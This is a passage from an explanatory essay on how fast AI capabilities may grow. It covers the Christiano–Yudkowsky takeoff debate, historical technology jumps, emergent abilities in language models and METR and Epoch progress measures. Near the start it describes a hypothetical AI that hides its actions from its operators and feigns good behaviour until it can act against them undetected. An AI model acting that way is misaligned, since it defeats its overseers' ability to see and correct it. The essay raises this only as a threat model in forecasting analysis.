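His point about regulation is harder to dismiss. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, he says, and most of the delay comes from getting permission to sell it. An AI that designed one in an hour would barely change when people received it. He therefore expects the economy to grow at close to its usual rate until an AI is powerful enough to ignore the rules. Christiano thinks AI could still transform the production of robots, solar panels, semiconductors and much else. Some countries may forbid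 this, but he doubts that the whole world would.

AI's usefulness may rise gradually because AI can complement people before it replaces them. The AI researcher Richard Ngo points out in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) that an animal, by contrast, has to do everything necessary for its own survival.

AI could become more useful gradually and still become dangerous suddenly. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants to act against its operators and can hide 95% of what it does from them. It expects to be caught, so it does nothing and looks well behaved. A slightly better AI that can hide everything does act against them, so a small difference in ability leads to a complete change in behaviour. Christiano's argument doesn't rule this out, and he has said that his prediction is about the performance of AI systems, not whether the risk will emerge gradually.

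### Jumps in the history of technology

Since both sides appeal to history, AI Impacts tried to count how often technologies jump. Its researchers collected possible examples from their own knowledge, online searches and readers, to whom they offered a bounty. For each, they looked for measures with long records, such as the longest bridge span or the speed of a message across the Atlantic. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, and report that 20 of the trends had at least one jump worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

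The group calls a jump robust if a researcher judged it a clear break from an established trend, and many of these were not. Katja Grace, who led the work, describes ten events that caused robust jumps of more than a hundred years in Grace (2020), *Discontinuous progress in history*:

| Event | Measure that jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
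| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
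| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

The nuclear figure can be roughly checked. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful, which is two doublings. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That is about 11 more doublings, which would have taken more than 5,000 years at the old rate.

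Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one robust jump of more than a hundred years. AI Impacts chose these trends because they looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats 32% as a loose upper bound on how often technologies jump. Grace still came to think that jumps were more common than she had believed, because many turned up where nobody had been looking for them.

The investigation gives two other rates. In any given year, an average trend had about one chance in a thousand of a large robust jump. But such jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in an average trend, so a level of performance picked at random had about a 14% chance of falling within one. The 14% is more relevant to whether AI will become transformative in a jump, because that question is about a level of ability, not a particular year. This figure also comes from trends that looked likely to jump, so the figure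 for a typical technology is probably lower.

Some of the jumps came from steady progress on another measure. According to Grace, the Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But aeroplanes couldn't fly that far until 1919. By then, after sixteen years of improvement, they were about four times as fast as the fastest liners, so the transatlantic speed record jumped in a single day.

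Ballistic missiles had a stricter threshold. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must travel extremely fast to cross an ocean. Once rockets had the range, they were certain to be far faster than aeroplanes. Grace notes that someone following both trends could have forecast the jump.

AI Impacts also found more jumps in features of products, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures, with averages of 4.6 and 0.7 per trend. A builder can make a ship enormous by sacrificing its other qualities. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. This pattern gives some support to Christiano, because the builders of AI will mostly be trying to make it useful, and usefulness is harder to increase that way.

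Less reassuringly, Grace also observes that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, such a change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards rather than a return to the old trend.

The investigation included two AI trends, chess program strength and image recognition accuracy, and neither had a jump equal to more than ten years of progress. This is weak evidence of smoothness, because the image recognition trend had only two years of earlier data and ten years of progress is a very high threshold in AI.

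### Sempere's estimate from 50 technologies

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been looking for jumps. He read about each one and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous. Nineteen seemed to have had a discontinuity, 13 might have, and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies.

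To compare this with AI Impacts' results, Sempere guessed that closer study would confirm a third of the 12 as large and robust. That leaves four of the 50 technologies, or 8%, which he rounded to about 10%. His guess can be checked against a small sample. AI Impacts had studied seven of the technologies he thought had probably had big discontinuities, and had confirmed three. At that rate, about five of his 12 would be confirmed, or 10% of the 50.

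He also estimated that technologies waited an average of 88 years for their first big discontinuity, leaving out printing and counting from 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever was later. This suggests that a technology that is going to have a jump has roughly a 1% chance of it each year. Multiplying by the 10% of technologies that have one gives about 0.1% a year, close to AI Impacts' figure.

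For AI, Sempere raised the chance of a large robust discontinuity to about 30%, partly because he thought GPT-3 might have been a jump for language models. He said the adjustment was not principled and that he might change it substantially with more thought. He also cautioned that his judgments were subjective and relied mostly on Wikipedia articles, that his interest in discontinuities might have led him to see too many, and that the estimates might apply only while humans are doing the research.

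It is also unclear what counts as one technology. The list included broad fields such as robotics as well as narrow products such as condoms. AI is a broad field, so jumps could occur in many places, and most wouldn't matter much to the world. For example, a sudden improvement in diagnosing one type of cancer would be a discontinuity in AI but wouldn't make AI transformative.

Sempere's 10% is probably the better starting point for an ordinary technology, and AI Impacts' 32% is more like an upper limit. Both are too high to dismiss a jump, but anyone who thinks a jump in AI is likely still needs a reason to think AI differs from other technologies. There are several possible reasons.

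### Apes and humans

Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, and only humans have built cities and spacecraft. Yudkowsky infers that a small change in the design of a mind can greatly expand what it can do. Evolution had time to add only a limited number of genes, so the difference between the two species can't be very complicated. The abilities that helped early humans chip stone axes and outwit one another turned out to be enough for nuclear physics, which none of their ancestors had needed. AI developers could stumble on a similar change.

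Christiano considers this the best argument for a sudden takeoff, but he thinks the analogy is weak because evolution selects for leaving more offspring, not for producing technology. A talent for science would have been of little use to a lone chimpanzee. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at science or at passing on what they knew, but evolution would not have selected for them. When circumstances changed and such abilities began to help individuals reproduce, evolution could improve them quickly. AI developers want useful systems from the beginning, so they will make each improvement as soon as they find it. An AI with a chimpanzee's share of general intelligence would therefore be far more useful than a chimpanzee.

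AI Impacts adds that individual humans may not be so much cleverer than other apes. Much of our success could come from language, which lets groups build up knowledge over generations.

Ngo divides Christiano's reply into two claims. He gives a 50% chance to the first, that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance to the second, that people will continually pursue every simple, powerful change to their AIs. If the claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 15%.

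He doubts the claim about animals because of how culture accumulates. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about ten learners on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95% it passes through about 20, and at 99% about 100. A modest improvement in memory or attention can therefore double how long a skill lasts. Culture may have been nearly useless to animals below a certain level of ability and suddenly valuable above it, however hard evolution had been selecting for it. If so, the jump reflects something about intelligence itself, and AI could go through it too.

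Ngo recalls that AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early type in their book *Perceptrons*. He also thinks that AI is unusually easy to misunderstand, because researchers choose only the broad design of a neural network and training sets the details. If new ideas work by making better use of compute, a missed idea could become more useful the longer it goes unnoticed, because an idea that would have given a small improvement on a small computer could give a very large improvement on a later, larger one.

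Ngo still moved only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff. Even if Christiano's reply fails, that only means the human case remains some evidence for a jump.

The essay *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* makes a related criticism. Evolution changes a species in small steps, so if those steps led to a rapid gain in ability, some small changes to a mind must produce large gains. A developer who deliberately looks for the fastest improvement seems more likely to find those changes than evolution was. One response is that evolution began selecting for general intelligence very late and then made quick but continuous progress, so the human gain in ability was abrupt only by the standards of evolution.

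Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), argues that the human leap in capability came from escaping a bottleneck that AI doesn't have. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns dies with it, and the genes it passes on change very slowly. Humans began to pass on what they had learned, so learning could accumulate over thousands of generations. Language models already have the benefit of that change because they start from a large part of what people have written down.

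Pope's explanation seems better than the idea that human brains crossed a sharp threshold of intelligence, because it accounts for why people with much the same brains achieved so much more in the last few thousand years than in the hundred thousand before. But AI could still have some other bottleneck. Current models might lack a way to keep learning from long experience, for example, and removing that limit could produce a sudden jump in capability. We can't estimate how likely that is from a single case in evolution.

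### One missing algorithm

If an undiscovered simple algorithm underlies general intelligence, finding it could cause a jump. AI Impacts lists some reasons to suspect such an algorithm exists. Evolution produced human intelligence fairly quickly, and the mental steps needed to play Go may be enough for many other kinds of thinking.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies AI modelled on the brain, defends this view in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He argues that the human brain uses a fairly simple core learning method, which large language models lack and won't acquire through scaling. He expects researchers to find it eventually. Once systems that use it start to look impressive, he thinks they may need only about 0 to 30 person-years of further research to surpass people in essentially every field. A small team could do that much work in a few months or years.

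Byrnes's missing ingredient would therefore arrive abruptly. But if existing methods already contain the essential algorithm, the remaining work is mostly adding hardware and making adjustments, and progress should be as smooth as that work.

AI Impacts' main objection is that people have invented many simple things, few of which caused large jumps. Neural networks, for example, are a fairly simple idea, but they took decades to outperform the alternatives at important tasks. The disagreement therefore depends mainly on Byrnes's estimate, since a missing algorithm would cause a jump only if it needed little refinement.

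The size of the jump would also depend on what the new system replaced. AI Impacts argues that easy copying doesn't by itself create a jump, and gives the example of a better audio player. A company can copy the program to millions of computers at once, but most of them already have one that is nearly as good. For the same reason, the more language models can do by the time someone finds the missing algorithm, the smaller the jump in what AI as a whole can do.

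### Choosing the measure afterwards

Yudkowsky also doubts that smooth curves help forecasters much. After almost any surprise, people can find some quantity that had been rising steadily, but as Alexander's account explains, it is hard to know beforehand which quantity to plot. When Christiano spoke of the rate of progress in AI, Yudkowsky asked what the vertical axis would be on a graph of it.

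Christiano suggested tracking how much compute a given task requires as methods improve, or the quality of the results that a fixed budget buys. For games, he suggested plotting Elo ratings, which measure a player's strength from wins and losses, against time or research spending. He expected Go to look fairly smooth after allowing for the extra money that DeepMind spent. In a follow-up discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether he pictured neural networks as a noticeable jump on the graph of chess programs' strength.

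The missile in AI Impacts' data shows that both sides have a point. Rocket range and speed were rising steadily, and anyone who plotted them could have forecast the 1957 jump. But someone interested in how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic would naturally have plotted ships and aeroplanes, and that graph showed no sign of the jump.

Measures that look smooth to specialists may also mean little to everyone else. European ships grew larger and better over centuries, but to the Aztecs they appeared all at once. A government may likewise learn little from a language model's steadily falling loss.

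Since people can also pick a measure that happened to jump, a fair test requires each side to name a measure in advance and predict how it will change. Yudkowsky was reluctant to do this, and Christiano told him that without such predictions he couldn't claim that events had surprised his opponents.

### What the two men forecast

The participants spent much of the 2021 conversation looking for something to bet on. This went badly because the two views lead to similar forecasts for most of the years before AI becomes overwhelming. Yudkowsky could win a bet on the central disagreement only when the world was about to end. His theory allows for sudden gains in ability, but he expected regulation to stop most of them from showing up as income. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved greatly in two and programmers everywhere adopted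 it.

Christiano was more willing to give numbers. In the months after the conversation, he put about 30% on a fast takeoff by his own definition, and 10–20% on the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky describes. He also gave a 25% chance that automation would make the world economy grow by more than 10% a year for four years in a row before 2045. That forecast is still open, and Yudkowsky thought such growth would be better evidence for Christiano's view than for his own.

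Two of Christiano's other forecasts did less well. He guessed that Codex would quickly reach some level of revenue below $10 million a year and then double annually. Starting from $10 million in 2021, that would give at most $160 million in 2025. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that its coding tool, Claude Code, was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, six months after its general release. The comparison is loose because Claude Code is a different company's product, but the AI coding business grew much faster than he expected. That growth came through a long series of improving products, so he was wrong more about how fast it would be than about whether it would be continuous.

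He also expected competitors to erode the large markup that Nvidia charged for its AI chips, and its shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, such as the chip manufacturer TSMC. By the end of 2024, Nvidia's shares were worth about six times as much as at the time of the conversation, and TSMC's less than twice as much. This is weak evidence against the premise that competition quickly removes large advantages, because Nvidia kept a valuable lead for years in a market that everyone could see was important.

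Yudkowsky has also made a concession. When Ngo asked him in Ngo and Yudkowsky whether GPT-3's abilities were evidence for Christiano's view over his own, he said they were some evidence for a view close to Christiano's.

Christiano and Yudkowsky found one disagreement with a deadline, about whether an AI could soon win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest of six difficult problems for secondary school students. Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more.

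The two staked only their credit as forecasters, not money. Yudkowsky had given the event a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so if it happened, anyone who had trusted them equally should afterwards favour Yudkowsky by two to one. If it didn't, they should favour Christiano by only about 1.1 to one, the ratio of 92% to 84%.

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced that experimental language models had solved five of that year's six problems, just enough for a gold medal. Christiano confirmed that he had lost. Neither model solved the hardest problem, so his forecast of a 4% chance that an AI would do so held up well.

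Christiano had said beforehand that if he lost, he might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. A gold medal would suggest that engineering effort could produce abilities sooner than the steady growth of models implied. He planned to raise these probabilities by less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and never solved the hardest problem, which is what happened.

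The result doesn't support much more than that. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) found the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. The bet also didn't separate the two theories very well. A commenter thought most people working in deep learning would have given a higher probability than Yudkowsky did, and Christiano admitted this made him uneasy about his side of the bet. He had also warned that the bet would show little about continuity in crowded fields, because few people had worked on automated theorem proving and there was almost no earlier trend to extrapolate.

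## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

A language model's average loss falls smoothly as developers enlarge it, but its score on a particular task may stay near zero through several sizes and then rise steeply. Researchers call an ability that appears this way emergent. If many abilities behave like this, small models are a poor guide to what larger ones will do, and long-term planning could be among the abilities that appear without warning. But if the steep rise comes mostly from how people score the tests, a forecaster with a better measure could have predicted it.

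### Emergent abilities in the models of 2020 to 2022

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores stay near the level of random guessing until models reach some critical size and then rise well above it, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

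One of their curves shows scores on a test of three-digit addition, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute. Their scores began to rise sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations, which corresponds to a model with 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models began to rise later, at 10^23 operations and 68 billion parameters. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives figures for three-digit addition alone: 1% correct at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

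Wei and colleagues catalogued 137 abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked. They didn't think the model size at which an ability appears was fixed for a given task, since better training data could lower it.

The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when it saw one example, and its developers suggested that the design of the network or its training objective might be to blame. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, with about eight times as much compute, and it scored above chance. The task therefore didn't require a new kind of network. A single case can't show that scaling will also produce the planning an agent needs, but it is a reason for caution about blaming a model's failure on something missing from its design or training.

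Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) point out in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that some researchers use "emergent" more loosely, for any ability that developers did not explicitly train. Such an ability can still improve smoothly with scale. Planning could therefore appear gradually in a base model without anyone having trained for it.

### All-or-nothing scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that most of these leaps come from the choice of score. The argument starts from the smooth fall in loss. A token's loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, so p rises smoothly as the loss falls.

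Now suppose that a task needs k correct steps in a row, such as the digits of a sum, and that the scorer gives one point for a perfect answer and nothing otherwise. If the model gets each step right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent of one another, the chance of a perfect answer is

score = p^k

For a task of 50 steps, the formula gives these results:

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of a perfect answer |
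|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10 | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 61% |

The middle column shows that the model improves in every row. The score in the last column appears flat at first, then rises sharply. A small test makes the early part look even flatter. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 60% chance of scoring zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models of the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of perfect answers, the same outputs improved steadily with model size. When they generated many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as p^k implies.

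They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many contributors. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities there appeared under just two scoring methods. One required the output to match the correct answer exactly, and the other gave a point only if the model assigned the highest probability to the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Finally, they produced apparent leaps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by using similar all-or-nothing scoring.

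The GPT-3 addition figures allow a rough check of the formula. If a three-digit answer counts as three steps, success rates of 1%, 8% and 80% imply that the models got each digit right about 22%, 43% and 93% of the time. The success rate rose by about 6 points per doubling of model size between the first two models and about 19 points per doubling between the last two. Accuracy per digit rose by about 19 points per doubling and then about 13, so by this measure the largest model did not improve unexpectedly fast.

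Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell as small models grew, even while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought harsh scoring was at most a partial explanation, because scores also jumped on multiple-choice questions, which have no long chain of steps.

### What the argument does for forecasters

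People often need an exactly correct answer. Berti and colleagues give the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that outputs 2724 has only one wrong digit, so it does well on a metric that counts wrong tokens, although it is off by 7,000. An accountant would be right to say that the program suddenly became usable at some size. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that someone who measured accuracy per step in smaller models could have predicted this change, but they haven't shown that the change is unreal.

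Such a prediction requires knowing a task's steps and how to score them, which is easy for addition and hard for running a business. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the work doesn't explain how to predict which scores will improve abruptly, or when. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, claimed in a heading of its announcement of the result that artificial general intelligence will be foreseeable. That goes much too far, since the experiments covered short tasks with known answers.

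The argument does help with tests on which every earlier model scored zero. Accuracy per step, or the loss on the correct answer, can improve for years while the score stays at zero, so it may show a trend that the scores don't.

### How reliability per step limits the length of a task

The same formula can be turned round to ask how long a task a model can manage. Setting p^k equal to one half and solving for k gives

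k = ln 0.5 / ln p

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a task of about 69 steps half the time. At 99.9%, it completes a task of about 693 steps half the time. When errors are rare, the task length a model can complete half the time is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so a model with a tenth as many errors can do tasks about ten times as long.

An improvement in per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% is easy to miss on short tasks. It raises the success rate from 95% to 99.5% on a five-step task, but from 0.7% to 61% on a 500-step task. If a developer kept halving the error rate at regular intervals, the length of task the model could complete at a given success rate would double each time, which is one possible reason why measurements of time horizons show exponential growth. A model could thus become able to carry out long projects just by making fewer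 mistakes, without gaining any new underlying ability.

All this assumes that mistakes are independent and equally likely at every step. Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that the assumption is false, though they find it a good enough approximation for arithmetic. The assumption fails in several ways on longer tasks.

Mistakes may be concentrated in certain tasks. Suppose a model does 90% of ten-step tasks perfectly and gets every step wrong in the rest. Its average accuracy per step is 0.9, so the formula predicts a success rate of 35%, but the true rate is 90%. If a task contains one step the model can never do, however, the model will fail the task no matter how accurate it is on the other steps.

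A model can also complete longer tasks by correcting its mistakes. If it makes an error in one step out of 100 but notices and repairs nine errors out of ten, only one step in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected error. The length of task it completes half the time then rises from about 69 steps to about 693, even though it makes errors just as often. Such repairs are easier in software with automatic tests than in surgery or negotiation, where there may be no second attempt.

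Under the simple formula, a success rate of 60% should fall to 0.6% on tasks that take ten times as long, if those tasks have ten times as many steps. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues found that the success rate on office tasks fell by only about 7 percentage points. The formula explains how small gains in reliability can make much longer tasks feasible, but it poorly predicts the success rate on any particular kind of work.

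### Thresholds that remain under smoother scores

Some leaps remain even when researchers give partial credit. Berti and colleagues list several from Wei and colleagues' data, including French-to-English translation and questions about the periodic table. They also object that Schaeffer and colleagues set a very strict standard for emergence in their analysis of BIG-Bench, requiring the total rise in score to be 100 times the median change from one model to the next. For four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total rise would be only 8.5 times the median change.

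Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for thresholds in a model's loss instead of its size. They pretrained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The three main ones had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens of training and tested the copies on 12 tasks. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size.

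On eight of the tasks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU (a multiple-choice examination in 57 subjects), a similar Chinese examination, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese. All three models stayed at chance on these four until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. Chance on MMLU is about 25% correct, because each question has four options, and the models stayed at that level for a large part of training.

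Du and colleagues repeated the two examinations with smoother scores. The probability that the model gave to the correct option showed the same threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so that lower is better, was already falling before the threshold. This needn't mean that the model was learning the subjects, because the score also falls when a model that is only guessing becomes less overconfident. With four options, a model that puts all its confidence in one at random has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that gives each option 25% has a score of 0.75.

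This is good evidence that harsh scoring doesn't explain every flat stretch. However, performance climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, so the result is a change of slope rather than a jump. Predicting where the slope will change is difficult. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens, and all of them stayed near chance on the four harder tasks, so nobody could have located the threshold from them. Forecasters also can't apply the 2.2 figure to other models, because the loss depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into tokens.

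Some of the rise in MMLU scores may also have little to do with knowledge. A model has to learn to answer with one of the offered letters before the test can measure its knowledge of law or medicine. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, point out that developers increasingly use what they know about tests to choose training data, without including the test questions themselves. A model that has practised the format could pass the threshold at a smaller size than one that hasn't, and comparing the two would then give the wrong size for when the ability emerges.

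An experiment by Gu and colleagues, which Berti and colleagues describe, challenges Schaeffer and colleagues more directly. Gu's team mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text and measured how well models learned the facts in them. Learning changed abruptly at certain model sizes and at certain proportions of biographies. The loss itself changed abruptly, though it was supposed to change smoothly. A model's average loss over all its training text can still fall smoothly while its loss on one small part drops suddenly.

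Abrupt changes can also occur during the training of a single model. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model of only 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, and repeated the training five times. About 40% of the way through, the model went from producing mostly fragments to producing mostly words. The average length of its correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of its misspellings peaked and then collapsed. Its correct vocabulary grew over roughly a quarter of the training, so the change was quick but not instantaneous. The loss curve showed no sign of it. This supports the idea that a model can reorganise while its loss changes smoothly, but it does not show what happens as models get larger, because Hong and Hong used only one size.

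### Lucky and unlucky training runs

Developers usually train one model at each size, because training is expensive. A number called the seed determines each run's random starting parameters and the random order of its data. If the result depends on the seed, a curve through these models will mix the effect of scale with chance.

In one experiment in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) taught small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and one that mostly failed. When a single seed was followed across sizes, performance could appear to leap suddenly or rise gradually, depending on the seed.

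As the models grew, the proportion of successful runs rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs. But the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher with only one run at each size would probably have seen the most common result each time and reported a sudden jump in ability.

There was also a real threshold in the number of layers. Models with a single layer never learned the method, however wide they were, and successes first appeared quite suddenly at three layers. Most runs at that size still failed. The smallest model that can learn a skill may therefore be much smaller than the one in which people first notice it.

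To check whether all-or-nothing scoring had created the two groups, the researchers also replaced the share of perfect answers with a continuous measure, the worst loss on any token of the answer, and the groups remained. A third experiment shows why. Small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules, only one of which is correct in English. On test sentences where the rules gave different answers, most of the six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. A model that has learned the wrong rule makes the same mistake every time, so its errors are perfectly correlated.

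Zhao and colleagues started from an existing model with 0.5 billion parameters because training hundreds of large models would cost too much. They replaced part of its last layers with random values and trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, using 80 different seeds. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly all the models failed to produce valid answers. At 10% they split into two groups, and above 20% all of them scored around chance or better. A model three times the size reached that level consistently at 10%.

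This seems to be the best explanation of how both sides of the dispute could be right about their own data. An individual model either has the skill or lacks it, but the chance of acquiring it changes smoothly with scale. Luck may matter less in the largest models, which learn from far more varied data, and larger models were usually more consistent in these experiments.

A developer who trains one very large model can't observe that chance directly, so they may not see the smooth trend. Tests on smaller models may help. Zhao and colleagues cite a finding by Snell and colleagues that some emergent abilities appear in smaller models after extra training on the relevant task. A developer could use such training to look for abilities that the next model might acquire without it.

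### From single models to the whole field

The leaps mostly disappear across large numbers of models. In *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs*, Sun, Wang and Søgaard (2024) used results from a public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, for 1,186 models with between 10 million and 180 billion parameters. Each model had taken the same six tests. For each test, the researchers fitted a flexible curve relating score to model size, allowing for differences between types of network.

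None of the curves stayed flat for a long stretch and then jumped, though MMLU scores only began to rise at about 1.3 billion parameters. Larger models generally did better up to about 7 billion parameters. Beyond that, the relation between size and score became less predictable, and the largest models scored lower than the smallest on a test of truthfulness. According to Berti and colleagues, a later version of the study by Sun and Wang added 4,569 models on six harder tests and again found no sharp transition.

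This doesn't refute Wei and colleagues, who followed families of models that a single developer had trained in similar ways. The leaderboard mixes hundreds of developers' models, which differ in training data as well as size. Their average can rise smoothly even if every family's score jumps. For example, if ten families each jumped from 0% to 100% at a different size, their average would rise in ten steps of 10 points.

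For someone forecasting AI as a whole, though, the average is often the relevant quantity. An average over 100 skills rises by only one percentage point when a single skill goes from 0% to 100%. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) tests how predictable the field is. It uses the leaderboard to estimate the best score models could reach on each task, then compares these limits with the results of newer models, including some from late 2025. The limits held on every task except the hardest mathematics problems, where several models were notable outliers.

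An ability that improves sharply with scale may still improve slowly in calendar time. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% with about 13 times as much training compute. If the compute in the largest training runs triples every year, a 13-fold increase takes nearly two and a half years. A developer that skips the intermediate sizes can make that increase in a single release, as OpenAI did in going from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

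Averages are much less reassuring when an ability is dangerous as soon as one model has it. If luck matters at large scale, the first model with the ability will appear earlier when many developers are training models. For example, if each training run has a 10% chance of producing the ability, at least one of ten independent runs has a 65% chance of producing it, even though a typical model still lacks it.

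Averaging across skills also smooths out sudden gains only if the skills improve at different times. Noticing and repairing mistakes helps with almost every long task, so a sudden gain in that ability would raise many scores at once. Planning could be another such ability. The experiments on arithmetic, examinations and grammar can't show whether planning would appear suddenly, because none of them required a model to pursue a goal over many steps.

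## What measurements of AI progress show

Forecasters need a record of AI progress several years long, but most tests stop distinguishing between the best models sooner than that, because the models' scores get close to the maximum. Most of the evidence on whether progress has been continuous comes from two measures that avoid this problem, the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI and time horizons from METR.

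### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one model scores 80% on an easy test and another scores 40% on a hard one, the scores alone don't show which is better. Examiners have the same difficulty with pupils who sat different papers. They deal with it through item response theory, which estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

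p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the ability of the model, b is the difficulty of the question, and a says how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If a is 1, a model one unit better has a 73% chance, and a model two units better has an 88% chance. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test end up on one scale, so long as other models link the tests.

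The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this idea to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025). The points have no meaning outside the index, so a rise from 150 to 155 doesn't show what new work a model can do. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes this as a drawback of combining so many tests.

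### How METR measures time horizons

METR measures AI ability in units of human working time. It pays skilled people to attempt self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few usable attempts and used an expert's estimate instead. Each AI model, running inside a scaffold, then attempts every task about six times, and a program scores the results.

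The last step is to fit a curve that relates success to task length:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and β measures how sharply p falls each time the length doubles. The time horizon, h, is the length at which p is 50%. For example, with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, a model would succeed on 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. It would reach 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less, which is why horizons at 80% reliability are much shorter than those at 50%.

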